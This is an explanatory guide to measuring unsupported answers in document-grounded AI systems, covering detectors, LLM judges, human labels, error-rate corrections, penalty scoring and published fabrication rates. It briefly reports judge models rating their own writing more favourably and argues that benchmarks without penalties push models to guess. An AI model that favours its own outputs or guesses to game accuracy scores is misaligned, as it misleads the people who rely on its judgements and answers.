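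Classifiers can fail badly on material unlike their training data. In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) tested several classifiers on a coding assistant's answers, about half of which contained a planted error. MiniCheck's 7-billion-parameter version caught every error, but only half of its flags were right, so it must have flagged nearly every answer. HHEM's flags were also right half the time, no better than flagging at random. In most cases the classifiers and judges treated correct new code as unsupported because it wasn't in the source.

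Vectara also uses a commercial version of HHEM to run a public leaderboard. Vectara says it asks each model to summarise over 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), using only the text of each article. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that HHEM scores below 0.5. It excludes refusals, which are reflected in a separate answer rate. When the current version launched, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%, and the newly released Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%.

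Vectara sells HHEM and a tool for correcting hallucinations, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure the problem. The leaderboard also tests summaries rather than answers to questions, so a low hallucination rate on it is weak evidence about how a model handles unanswerable questions. A model is unlikely to mention the mountain's height when summarising the leaflet, but it may supply a number when a visitor asks for one.

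### Splitting a response into claims

One sentence can contain both kinds of statement, as in "Mount Fuji, which is 3,776 m high, has a gate fee of 4,000 yen." Claim checking handles this in three steps:

1. A program or model splits the response into single factual claims.
2. A verifier compares each claim with the document, or with the most relevant part of it.
3. The program reports the unsupported claims, or the share of claims that the document supports.

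The visitor's answer contains two claims, that the gate fee is 4,000 yen and that Mount Fuji is 3,776 m high. The verifier should match the first to the sentence "Each climber pays 4,000 yen at the gate" in the document and find no support for the second. It should then report that one of the two claims is supported and flag the height.

Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how well this works on responses from RAGTruth. They took 916 responses that another detector had already flagged and split them into 7,926 claims, about nine each. For each claim, they asked Qwen-2.5-32B, an open-weight model, whether the source supported it. They calculated a support score, P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)), from the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No", and flagged any claim that scored below 0.5.

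The researchers could match 6,921 of the claims to human annotations. The verifier caught 86% of the unsupported claims, but only 40% of its flags were correct. Flagging only claims with a score below 0.1 raised the share of correct flags to 46% but lowered the share of unsupported claims caught to 79%.

The more claims a response contains, the more likely a verifier is to raise a false alarm. If a verifier wrongly flags 10% of supported claims, independently of one another, it will flag at least one claim in 61% of fully supported nine-claim responses (1 − 0.9⁹). The verifier in this study wrongly flagged 27% of supported claims. It flagged at least one claim in 83.5% of the 176 responses that RAGTruth's annotators had marked clean. These were difficult cases, since another detector had already wrongly flagged them.

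Answers to questions were harder for the verifier to check than summaries. Its median support score was 0.56 for claims from answers and 0.97 for claims from summaries, so a single threshold gives very different results on the two tasks.

Splitting a response into claims can also go wrong. One source reported that a woman could receive 15 years in prison, and the response added that she "was arrested on March 26". The program kept both statements in one claim, so deleting that claim would also remove the supported half. Splitting too finely can produce claims that nobody can check, such as "It is 3,776 m high" with no indication of what "it" refers to.

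Splitting a summary into separate claims before checking it seems to help small classifiers most. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) compared checking whole summaries with checking separate claims on four datasets. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of unsupported items that a detector flags and the share of supported items that it passes. Guessing scores 50%. Checking separate claims raised the score of the 355-million-parameter MiniCheck from 62.5% to 68.8%, but lowered that of the 7-billion-parameter version from 73.5% to 71.2%.

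### LLM judges

An LLM judge receives the document, the question, the response and written instructions, and returns either a verdict on the whole response or a label for each part. It can read longer documents than most classifiers and is better at multi-step reasoning, such as working out that the trail is closed in October. Each verdict requires a call to a large model.

How well a language model detects unsupported statements depends heavily on its prompt. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried seven prompts on each of three judge models and compared the verdicts with human labels. Of the responses that people had labelled ungrounded, GPT-4o accepted 32% as grounded with one prompt and 98% with another. Under the better prompt, the judge had to label every sentence and quote the passage that supports it, using no world knowledge beyond the trivial.

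#### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google, uses such judges to test long responses. It contains 1,719 requests that people wrote about documents in fields such as medicine, law and finance. The documents average 2,500 tokens and run up to 32,000. The first version worked as follows:

1. The model under test receives a document, a request and an instruction to use only the document. It writes a long response.
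2. Three judges decide whether the response meets the request. If all three reject it, it counts as inaccurate.
3. Each judge decides whether the document supports the whole response. One unsupported claim is enough to fail it.
4. Each judge's score for the model is the share of responses that it passed, after the disqualifications. The final score is the average over the judges.

The second step disqualifies uninformative answers, so a model can't score well by saying almost nothing. For example, a model could answer a question about why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter by saying that the company "faced challenges". The document would support that answer, but the reader wouldn't learn why revenue fell. These disqualifications lowered scores by 1 to 5 points.

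The first version of the FACTS Grounding benchmark averaged the scores given by three judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because models tend to favour their own writing. On average, the judges rated their own responses 3.23 points higher than those of other models. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest final score, 83.6%.

Version 2 appeared in December 2025, when Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, kept the documents and requests but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and revised their prompt. The scores were:

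| Model | Score (%) | Model | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 54.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | Grok 4 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | GPT-5.1 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | GPT-4.1 | 45.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | Grok 4 Fast | 43.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet Thinking | 61.8 | o3 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 | o4 mini | 29.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 56.1 | | |

Most of these scores have a margin of error of about two points. The two judges came second and third in the table, perhaps partly because they scored their own writing more favorably.

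The new judges are stricter, so the lower scores don't mean that models got worse. Cheng and colleagues tested old and new judges on 320 responses, 68 of which people had labelled as ungrounded. Under the old prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro caught 10 of the 68, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 19 and GPT-4o caught 20. Under the new prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 and GPT-5 caught 46. The stricter judges also wrongly rejected more of the 252 grounded responses. GPT-5 rejected 69 of them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro had rejected 3.

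FACTS Grounding is close to the document-only rule for the leaflet, since it penalizes a model for adding a correct fact from memory. But it includes only requests that the document can answer, so it measures what models add from outside the document, not whether they abstain when the document has no answer.

#### Showing the judge labelled examples

FaithJudge, which Tamber and colleagues developed at Vectara, gives the judge examples of human annotations. They tested it on FaithBench, a set of 75 articles, each with summaries by ten different models. Vectara's researchers chose these articles because existing detectors often disagreed about them. Human annotators marked the hallucinations and classed them as *unwanted*, *benign* (absent from the article but supported by world knowledge) or *questionable*.

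To grade one summary, FaithJudge shows the judge model the other nine summaries of the same article with their human annotations. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, this raised balanced accuracy from 68.8% to 84.0% on summaries that people had labelled either unwanted or consistent. The gain was smaller on RAGTruth's questions, from 81.6% to 85.4%.

FaithJudge's ranking of models was also closer to the human ranking than that of Vectara's HHEM leaderboard. Of the 45 pairs among the ten models in FaithBench, FaithJudge put 6 in the opposite order from the human ranking, and the HHEM leaderboard put 16 in the opposite order.

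FaithJudge can't grade responses to a new document until somebody has labelled other responses to it. It also often misses true additions. It passed 50 of the 84 benign summaries, or 60%, but only 19% of the unwanted ones. Adding the correct height of Mount Fuji when the document doesn't give it would be benign in this scheme, so under a document-only rule FaithJudge would miss many of the relevant failures.

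On RAGTruth material, FaithJudge flagged 14 of 150 summaries by an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1 of the model's 139 answers to questions. This is another reason not to assume that rates measured on summaries also apply to question answering.

### People marking the text

Human annotators read the document and the response, then mark the exact words that the document doesn't support. These stretches of text are called *spans*. In the visitor's answer, an annotator might mark "3,776 m" or the whole sentence.

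RAGTruth is the standard dataset of responses in which annotators have marked statements that the source does not support. It covers summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of businesses written from structured data. The annotators distinguished conflicts with the source from baseless additions, and evident cases from subtle ones. According to *LUMINA* (2025), the responses come from six models, and 2,700 of them are reserved for testing.

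RAGTruth's question-answering part has 5,767 responses to 989 questions. According to *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the share of responses with at least one span marked as a hallucination ranged from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B. These are old models, so detectors that do well on RAGTruth may do worse on the subtler errors of newer models.

In DelucionQA, a dataset from 2023, annotators labelled whole sentences in ChatGPT's answers to questions about a car manual. Sentence labels are quicker to make than labels for parts of sentences, but when only part of a sentence is unsupported, they don't show which part.

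Human annotators are the most expensive way to detect unsupported statements, and they are not always reliable. For *Real-World Summarization* (2025), crowdworkers marked errors in 496 short texts written from longer descriptions, for a total of nearly £800. Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks. When experts reviewed a sample of the marked spans, they found no error in slightly over half. The researchers suspected that workers marked whatever they couldn't quickly find in the source.

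Training helps annotators label sentences correctly, but they still make mistakes. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), 18 annotators were individually about 77% accurate after two rounds of training on labelling sentences from long documents. When two of them agreed on a label, it was right 89% of the time.

Annotators also miss errors. In one RAGTruth example, the source reported that an illness affected 95 passengers and 5 crew, 100 people in total. The model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew", and the annotators did not mark the mistake. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compared RAGTruth's labels with a revised set and found 1,546 responses where the two differed. In 676 of them, the original annotators had marked nothing and the revision added at least one span. About 8% of the added spans were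 intrusions of the model's prior knowledge, as with the height of Mount Fuji.

Some of a detector's apparent false alarms are real errors that the annotators missed. A tester can find them by having a second person read the cases where the detector's output differs from the labels.

### How well detectors agree with people

Balanced accuracy hides which kind of mistake a detector makes. The table separates the two, using the published counts and rates.

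| Detector | Labelled material | Unsupported items flagged | Supported items passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B trained on RAGTruth, from Mulakkayala and colleagues | 2,700 RAGTruth responses | 78% | 90% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B claim verifier, from Mulakkayala and colleagues | 6,921 claims from flagged RAGTruth responses | 86% | 73% |
| FaithJudge with o3-mini, from Tamber and colleagues | 599 FaithBench summaries, without benign and questionable cases | 81% | 87% |
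| Gemini 2.5 Flash, from Cheng and colleagues | 320 long responses in the style of FACTS | 49% | 83% |
| GPT-5, from Cheng and colleagues | The same 320 responses | 68% | 73% |

The rows can't be used to rank the detectors because the test material differs. A judge of long responses has to find one unsupported claim among many supported ones. The first row also overstates how well its method usually performs, since it reports the best of five training runs, one of which failed outright.

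A detector can classify most responses correctly even when most of its flags are wrong. GPT-5 flagged 115 of the 320 responses, and people agreed with 46 of those flags. Automatically deleting flagged text would therefore remove mostly good answers.

Unlike the early FACTS judges, which passed too much, some judges wrongly flag a large share of clean responses. Mulakkayala and colleagues had three open-weight models mark faulty spans in the 176 clean responses that their detector had wrongly flagged. Qwen-2.5-32B correctly passed 26% of them, Llama-3.1-70B 22% and Gemma-2-27B 2%. *LEMON* (2026), which used Qwen-2.5-32B to extend RAGTruth's labels, also found that over-flagging was the main error, especially on questions. Asking a judge to mark faulty spans may itself make it more likely to mark some.

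A small model trained to detect hallucinations can outperform a much larger model used as a judge. On RAGTruth, GPT-4 had an F1 score of 63.4 for finding responses with at least one hallucination. Kovács and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter detector partly on RAGTruth, and it scored 81.8. F1 is the harmonic mean of *precision* (the share of flagged responses that contain a hallucination) and *recall* (the share of responses containing a hallucination that are flagged).

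Finding the exact unsupported words is harder. The same detector had a *span F1* of only 57.4 on RAGTruth. This score, which *SOPO* (2026) describes as standard for the task, applies the same formula to individual characters, so it falls when the detector and a person mark different start or end points for the same error. If a person marks "3,776 m" and the detector marks the whole 27-character sentence, recall is 100% but precision is 7/27, so the span F1 is 41 even though both found the same mistake. A tester who only needs to know how many responses contain an error can ignore span F1.

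### Correcting a rate for the detector's errors

Suppose a detector flags 18% of a model's responses as unsupported. Some flags are false alarms, and the detector misses some unsupported responses, so 18% isn't the true rate. If the tester knows how often the detector makes each mistake, a formula can correct for both.

*Sensitivity* is the share of unsupported responses that the detector flags, and *specificity* is the share of supported responses that it passes. The flagged responses are the unsupported ones it catches plus the supported ones it flags by mistake:

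flagged = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

**true rate = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

If a detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 flags 18% of responses, the true rate of unsupported responses is (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 11.4%. Out of 1,000 responses, about 114 are unsupported, and the detector catches 91 of them. It also flags 89 of the 886 supported responses. About half of the flags are therefore false alarms, even though the detector classifies 89% of all responses correctly.

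Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation for language models. Some authors count a correct response as the positive case, which swaps the meanings of sensitivity and specificity, so a tester has to check which convention a published figure follows before using it.

The two error rates come from a *calibration set*, a sample of responses that both people and the detector have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include the uncertainty from that sample. Let *f* be the flagged share of *n* test responses, *t* the corrected rate, *s* the sensitivity measured on *m₁* unsupported responses, and *c* the specificity measured on *m₀* supported ones. Before small-sample adjustments, the variance of the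 corrected rate is:

[ *f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² *c*(1 − *c*)/*m₀* + *t*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m₁* ] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²

With 1,000 test responses and a calibration set of 100 supported and 100 unsupported ones, the 95% interval in the example is 11.4% plus or minus 8.3 points, which is too wide for most comparisons. Labelling 300 more supported responses narrows the margin to 5.2 points, whereas labelling 300 more unsupported ones only narrows it to 8.2. When failures are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, so the extra labelling should go to supported responses. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a small pilot sample first, then using it to decide how to divide the remaining labels between the two groups.

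The correction works poorly with a weak detector because its denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, gets close to zero. For Gemini 2.5 Flash as a FACTS judge, the denominator is about 0.32, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes an error of about three points in the corrected rate. The formula can also give a negative rate. This would happen if the detector in the example flagged only 8% of responses, which is fewer than would be expected from false alarms alone. The usual practice is then to report zero.

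Reusing one calibration set for several models saves labelling but can distort comparisons between them. Suppose two models both have a true hallucination rate of 10%, and the detector's sensitivity is 0.80 for both. Its specificity is 0.90 for the first model but 0.85 for the second, perhaps because the second paraphrases more. The detector will flag 17% of the first model's responses and 21.5% of the second's. Correcting both with the first model's figures gives 10% and 16.4%, which widens the false gap from 4.5 points to 6.4.

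Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case in real data, where judges marked two models' answers to exam questions. In biology, the same judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus one was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. A shared correction there ranked the more accurate model below the less accurate one with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model before deciding whether the models can share a correction.

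## Turning labels into error rates and comparing systems

The *unsupported-answer rate* is the share of unanswerable questions that a model answers. To calculate it, a tester has to label each response as an answer, an abstention or a premise denial, but some responses seem to fit more than one label.

### Labelling the responses

The easiest method is to give the model a fixed phrase for missing information and have a program look for it. One prompt in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (2026) instructs the model to reply with exactly "NO_ANSWER" if the evidence doesn't clearly support an answer. This works as long as models follow the instruction, but they often use their own words or add something after the phrase. For example, when a visitor with the Mount Fuji leaflet asks what the hut at the eighth station charges, a program might treat any reply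 containing "does not say" as an abstention.

| Reply | Program's label | Label from reading the whole reply |
|---|---|---|
| "The leaflet does not say." | Abstention | Abstention |
| "I can't find a price for that hut." | Answer | Abstention |
| "Probably about 9,000 yen, but I'm not sure." | Answer | Answer, with a hedge |
| "The leaflet does not say, but expect to pay about 9,000 yen." | Abstention | Answer |
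| "The leaflet does not say. There is no hut at the eighth station." | Abstention | Premise denial |

A refusal followed by a guess is the most harmful case, because the program records a failure as a success. If 8 of a model's replies to 50 unanswerable questions take this form, its measured unsupported-answer rate will be 16 percentage points too low.

Refusal codes also record why the model refused. In RefusalBench's single-passage set, GPT-4o gave the right reason for only 54.1% of its correct refusals, according to Muhamed and colleagues. A tester who only wants to know whether the model answered should accept any of the codes as a refusal.

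An LLM judge can recognise refusals that are worded in different ways. Some earlier studies used a program to score how similar a response was to a refusal, but *AbstentionBench* (2025) uses a judge because similarity scores miss many of the ways a model can abstain. The judge still needs a rule for replies that combine a refusal with something else. The instructions in *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) make a refusal invalid if the model also guesses, whether from the context or from memory. Thakur and colleagues, who count premise denials separately, found that their judge matched the majority of three human annotators on 96% of 70 responses. When two other models relabelled a larger sample, most of the disagreements were about refusals followed by a premise denial.

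Testers can also avoid the problem by asking the model to separate the parts of its reply. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), the model has to put any answer it commits to on a final line beginning "Answer:", even if it hedged. The format in *I-CALM* (2026) has one field for "I don't know" and another for the model's best guess, so a tester can count the guesses or ignore them.

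Hedges are worth recording because they help predict whether an answer is right. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) grouped the answers that a Qwen model gave from its own knowledge by how it hedged them. The model was right 79.9% of the time when it wrote that it was confident or certain, 41.7% when it wrote "I believe" or "likely", and 28.3% when it wrote "not sure" or "possibly". However, 67% of its answers contained no hedge.

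### Four rates for two systems

Suppose a tester asks two systems the same 200 questions about a set of trail leaflets. The leaflets contain answers to 150 of the questions but not to the other 50.

| Outcome | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, right answer | 132 | 111 |
| Answerable, wrong answer | 12 | 6 |
| Answerable, refused | 6 | 33 |
| Unanswerable, answered | 30 | 5 |
| Unanswerable, abstained | 20 | 45 |

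Both systems work under the document-only rule, so any answer to an unanswerable question counts as wrong. As in FACTS Grounding, an answer must also fulfill the request to count as right, so vague replies get no credit. Neither system denied a question's premise, a response that would need its own row.

| Rate | Formula | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on answerable questions | right answers / answerable questions | 132/150 = 88% | 111/150 = 74% |
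| False refusal rate | refused answerable questions / answerable questions | 6/150 = 4% | 33/150 = 22% |
| Unsupported-answer rate | answered unanswerable questions / unanswerable questions | 30/50 = 60% | 5/50 = 10% |
| Share of given answers that are wrong | all wrong answers / all answers | 42/174 = 24% | 11/122 = 9% |

A test with only answerable questions would favour System A by 14 points. System B would score lower because it refuses more of them, but when it did answer an answerable question, it was right 95% of the time, compared with 92% for System A. System A gives visitors an answer more often, but about a quarter of its answers in the full test were wrong.

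With only 50 unanswerable questions, the unsupported-answer rates are imprecise. A Wilson interval, which works better than the usual "plus or minus" formula when a count is small, gives the 95% range for *x* cases out of *n*:

( *x* + 1.92 ± 1.96 √( *x*(*n* − *x*)/*n* + 0.96 ) ) / ( *n* + 3.84 )

The range is 46% to 72% for System A, which answered 30 of the 50 questions, and 4% to 21% for System B, which answered 5. These ranges are far apart, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A third system that answered 10 would have a range of 11% to 33%, which overlaps with System B's, so the tester would need more questions to tell them apart.

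### Choosing a penalty for wrong answers

Someone who has to choose one system needs to decide how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. A simple score gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −*p* for a wrong answer:

- System A scores 132 − 42*p*.
- System B scores 111 − 11*p*.

The two systems score the same when *p* is 21/31, or about 0.68, and System B scores higher at any larger penalty. At *p* = 1, System A scores 90 and System B scores 100. At *p* = 4, System A scores −36 and System B scores 67.

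The break-even point comes from the 52 extra answers System A gives. It has 21 more right answers than System B and 31 more wrong ones, so the extra answers are right only 40% of the time. If an answer has probability *q* of being right and the penalty for a wrong answer is *p*, giving it scores *q* − *p*(1 − *q*) on average, which is better than abstaining only if *q* is greater than *p*/(1 + *p*). This threshold is about 40% when the penalty is 0.68, 50% when it is 1, and 80% when it is 4.

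If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing can't lower a model's score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that models keep guessing for this reason, since developers choose models and training methods by their accuracy. In their example, from a set of short factual questions called SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers nearly everything and gets over three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstains more and makes far fewer errors. An earlier version of the work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know".

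Kalai and colleagues also want the test to state the penalty in each question, so that a model can adjust how confident it must be before it answers. Without that instruction, a penalty score measures how a system behaves by default. System A might have refused more often if the questions had said that wrong answers lose points. A buyer who can't change a product's instructions probably cares most about the default, but a developer will also want to know whether the model can adjust to a stated penalty.

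### When few real questions are unanswerable

A quarter of the questions in this test are unanswerable, but in real use the share might be much lower. If *u* is the share of real questions that are unanswerable, *w* is the share of answerable questions that a system gets wrong, and *r* is its unsupported-answer rate, then:

wrong answers per 100 questions = 100 × [ (1 − *u*)*w* + *ur* ]

With *u* at 5%, System A gives 100 × (0.95 × 0.08 + 0.05 × 0.60), or 10.6 wrong answers per 100 questions.

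| Per 100 questions | System A, 25% unanswerable | System B, 25% unanswerable | System A, 5% unanswerable | System B, 5% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 66.0 | 55.5 | 83.6 | 70.3 |
| Wrong answers to answerable questions | 6.0 | 3.0 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| Answers to unanswerable questions | 15.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| False refusals | 3.0 | 16.5 | 3.8 | 20.9 |

System A's unsupported-answer rate is still 60%, but most of its wrong answers now come from questions that the leaflets do answer. The share of wrong answers among those it gives falls from 24% to 11%. For System B, that share falls from 9% to 6%, and the system now wrongly refuses about one question in five.

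The better choice of system can change too. System B now scores higher only if the penalty is above 2.1, compared with 0.68 in the test. At a penalty of 1, System B scores higher in the test, but System A would serve these users better. Testers should therefore report the rates for answerable and unanswerable questions separately, so that other people can apply their own mix of questions.

Summary scores often assume a particular mix of answerable and unanswerable questions without stating it clearly. Thakur and colleagues use a *balanced F1*, which assumes that half of all questions are unanswerable. It combines the share of answerable questions that a system attempts with the share of its attempts that fall on answerable questions. System A would score 75% and System B 83%. The score does not depend on whether the attempted answers are right.

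### More refusals or better judgement

System B might have achieved its 10% rate because it is better at detecting when the leaflet lacks an answer, or because it refuses whenever it is slightly uncertain, which also produces false refusals. Signal detection theory separates these explanations.

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) gives the standard formulas. *H* is the share of unanswerable questions that a system refuses, and *F* is its false refusal rate. *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(90%) is 1.28.

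- Discrimination: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- Threshold: *c* = −½ [ *z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*) ]

A higher *d′* means a system is better at telling the two kinds of question apart, and a lower *c* means it refuses more of both. System A has a *d′* of 1.50 and a *c* of 1.00, while System B has a *d′* of 2.05 and a *c* of −0.25. System B has a much stronger tendency to refuse, but it also seems better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

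The same formulas predict what would happen if each system kept its *d′* and changed only its threshold.

| False refusal rate | System A's unsupported-answer rate | System B's unsupported-answer rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 60% (measured) | 38% |
| 10% | 41% | 22% |
| 22% | 23% | 10% (measured) |
| 41% | 10% | 3% |

If System A refused as readily as System B, it would still answer 23% of the unanswerable questions. To lower that to 10%, it would have to refuse 41% of the questions that the leaflets answer. These predictions assume that the model's internal signal that an answer is missing follows a normal curve with the same spread for answerable and unanswerable questions, which may not hold. The formulas also fail if a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, so researchers usually add half a case to each count and one to each total.

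The test clearly shows that System B refuses more, but 200 questions are too few to be sure that it also discriminates better. The difference in *d′* is 0.55, with an approximate 95% interval from −0.2 to 1.3 if the two sets of results are treated as independent.

This distinction matters when someone reports a lower unsupported-answer rate after changing a prompt or retraining a model. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* found that prompts mostly moved the threshold, although it studied unsafe requests rather than missing information. Muhamed and colleagues found a similar trade-off between models. Those with fewer false refusals tended to answer more of the questions they should have refused (a correlation of −0.78 on single-passage items).

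A tester can also score questions in pairs, which rewards a system for telling when to answer and when to hold back. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that the agent should act on one and hold back on the other. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0%, and one that decides at random averages at most 25%. The best of 17 models scored 59.5%. The same scoring works for a question asked about two documents, only one of which contains the answer.

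Developers often try to reduce errors by making a model abstain when it is unsure. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that spotting a wrong answer and spotting an unanswerable question require different signals, so this method isn't enough. For example, a model may be rightly sure of Mount Fuji's height even though a supplied leaflet doesn't give it.

### Three commercial products tested with missing documents

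*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, August 2026) compared three commercial RAG products: CustomGPT.ai's, running Claude Sonnet 4.6; OpenAI's file search, running GPT-5.4; and Google's File Search, running Gemini 3 Flash. All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai.

They gave each product the same 1,000 web documents, one collected for each of 1,000 short factual questions from SimpleQA-Verified. For 18 questions, the document did not contain the answer. They kept these as *knowledge-gap canaries*, questions that a product should decline because its documents don't support any answer. They asked each product every question three times, giving 54 canary trials per product. A small model, GPT-5.4 nano, labelled each response as an attempt or an abstention, and three judges from different model families then graded the attempts.

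| Product | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy when answering | Abstentions | Canary trials answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemini) | 96.8% | 97.0% | 0.2% | 53 of 54 (98.1%) |
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 98.0% | 3.3% | 12 of 54 (22.2%) |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 97.5% | 11.1% | 9 of 54 (16.7%) |

The ranking by accuracy is the exact reverse of the ranking by canary rate. The canaries barely affect accuracy, because they are under 2% of the questions and many of the answers to them were true. Of the 53 canary answers from Google's product, 33 were correct, presumably recalled from training. Under a both-sources rule, those 33 would be good answers. On private documents, which a model can't have learned, Do Rosario and colleagues expect the same habit of answering from outside the document to produce invented answers, but they didn't test this.

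Only the gap between Google's product and the other two is well supported. The three repeats gave nearly identical results, so the effective sample size is closer to 18 than to 54. CustomGPT.ai's product answered the equivalent of 3 canaries out of 18, and OpenAI's answered 4. The Wilson interval for 3 out of 18 is 6% to 39%, which includes OpenAI's rate of 22% but is far below Google's rate.

The researchers also scored the products with a penalty of 4 for wrong answers, counting every canary answer as wrong. OpenAI's product came first with 0.862 points per question, followed by Google's with 0.793 and CustomGPT.ai's with 0.767, though the difference between the last two could be due to chance. With a penalty of 9, CustomGPT.ai's moved ahead of Google's. OpenAI's product led at all four penalties the researchers tried.

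Their employer has an obvious interest in the result, and its product does best on the canary rate, the measure they emphasise most. But they disclosed the conflict, published their logs and hid the product names from the judges. OpenAI's and Google's products were also told to rely on the documents and given wording for declining to answer, while CustomGPT.ai's product never received that wording. This probably put their own product at a disadvantage on the canaries.

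The OpenAI and CustomGPT.ai products have similar canary rates but very different rates of false refusal. Leaving out the canaries, CustomGPT.ai's product declined about 10% of the questions and OpenAI's about 2%, so OpenAI's seems better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In 89% of CustomGPT.ai's refusals on those questions, its search had returned no citations. The language model may therefore have been right to abstain, but the customer still didn't get an answer that was in the collection.

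## How often recent models answer without support, and what changes the rate

In one test, GLM 4.6, an open-weight model, made up answers to 7% of the unanswerable questions when the documents were 32,000 tokens long and 70% when they were 200,000 tokens long. A model's rate of unsupported answers also depends on how the system searches for passages, whether the model reasons before it replies, and the instructions in the prompt.

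### Invented documents of three lengths

The GLM 4.6 figures come from *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), which tested 35 open-weight models on RIKER, Roig's benchmark of invented leases and reports. The models ranged from 1 billion to several hundred billion parameters. Roig tested all 35 on 32,000 tokens of documents, 26 of them also on 128,000, and 11 of those on 200,000 as well. The study covered four temperature settings, with eight runs of each, and three makes of chip, using about 172 billion tokens in total. The make of chip usually changed a model's overall accuracy by less than a point.

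Roig's *fabrication rate* is the share of probes (questions about people, firms or details that the documents don't contain) that a model answers. The table shows each model's lowest rate at any setting.

| Model | 32,000 tokens (%) | 128,000 tokens (%) | 200,000 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19 | 3.19 | not run |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 3.37 | 12.43 | not run |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 5.06 | 9.72 | not run |
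| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.35 | 7.36 | not run |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.55 | 7.22 | not run |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 7.04 | 7.99 | 10.25 |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04 | 13.75 | 69.53 |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.27 | 10.42 | 46.73 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 26.51 | 30.62 | not run |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08 | 38.82 | 43.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.50 | 56.67 | not run |

The first seven rows list the only models that made up answers to fewer than 10% of the probes at 32,000 tokens. The median model made up answers to about a quarter. These rates are best cases, because Roig chose each model's temperature after seeing the results, which a developer can't do without running a similar test.

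No model stayed below 10% at 200,000 tokens. But five of the seven leaders at 32,000 tokens, including GLM 4.5, did not run at the longer length, so the result doesn't show that every good model would reach 10% there.

A model's rate on short documents is a poor guide to its rate on long ones, so a developer who plans to supply 200,000 tokens has to test at that length. GLM 4.7 improved between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, then answered nearly half the probes at 200,000. Longer inputs contain more documents, and so more names and figures that a model could mistake for the answer. Roig's design can't separate that effect from length itself.

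### Reading well and not inventing

Roig also asked ordinary questions that a single document answers. At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air got 91% of these right and Llama 3.1 70B got 90%, but GLM 4.5 Air invented answers to 3% of the probes and Llama 3.1 70B to 50%. Llama 4 Maverick got 97% of the ordinary questions right and still invented answers to 28% of the probes.

Answering ordinary questions correctly and avoiding fabrication are related abilities. The seven models with the lowest fabrication rates all got more than 91% of the ordinary questions right, but a high score on those questions doesn't guarantee a low fabrication rate.

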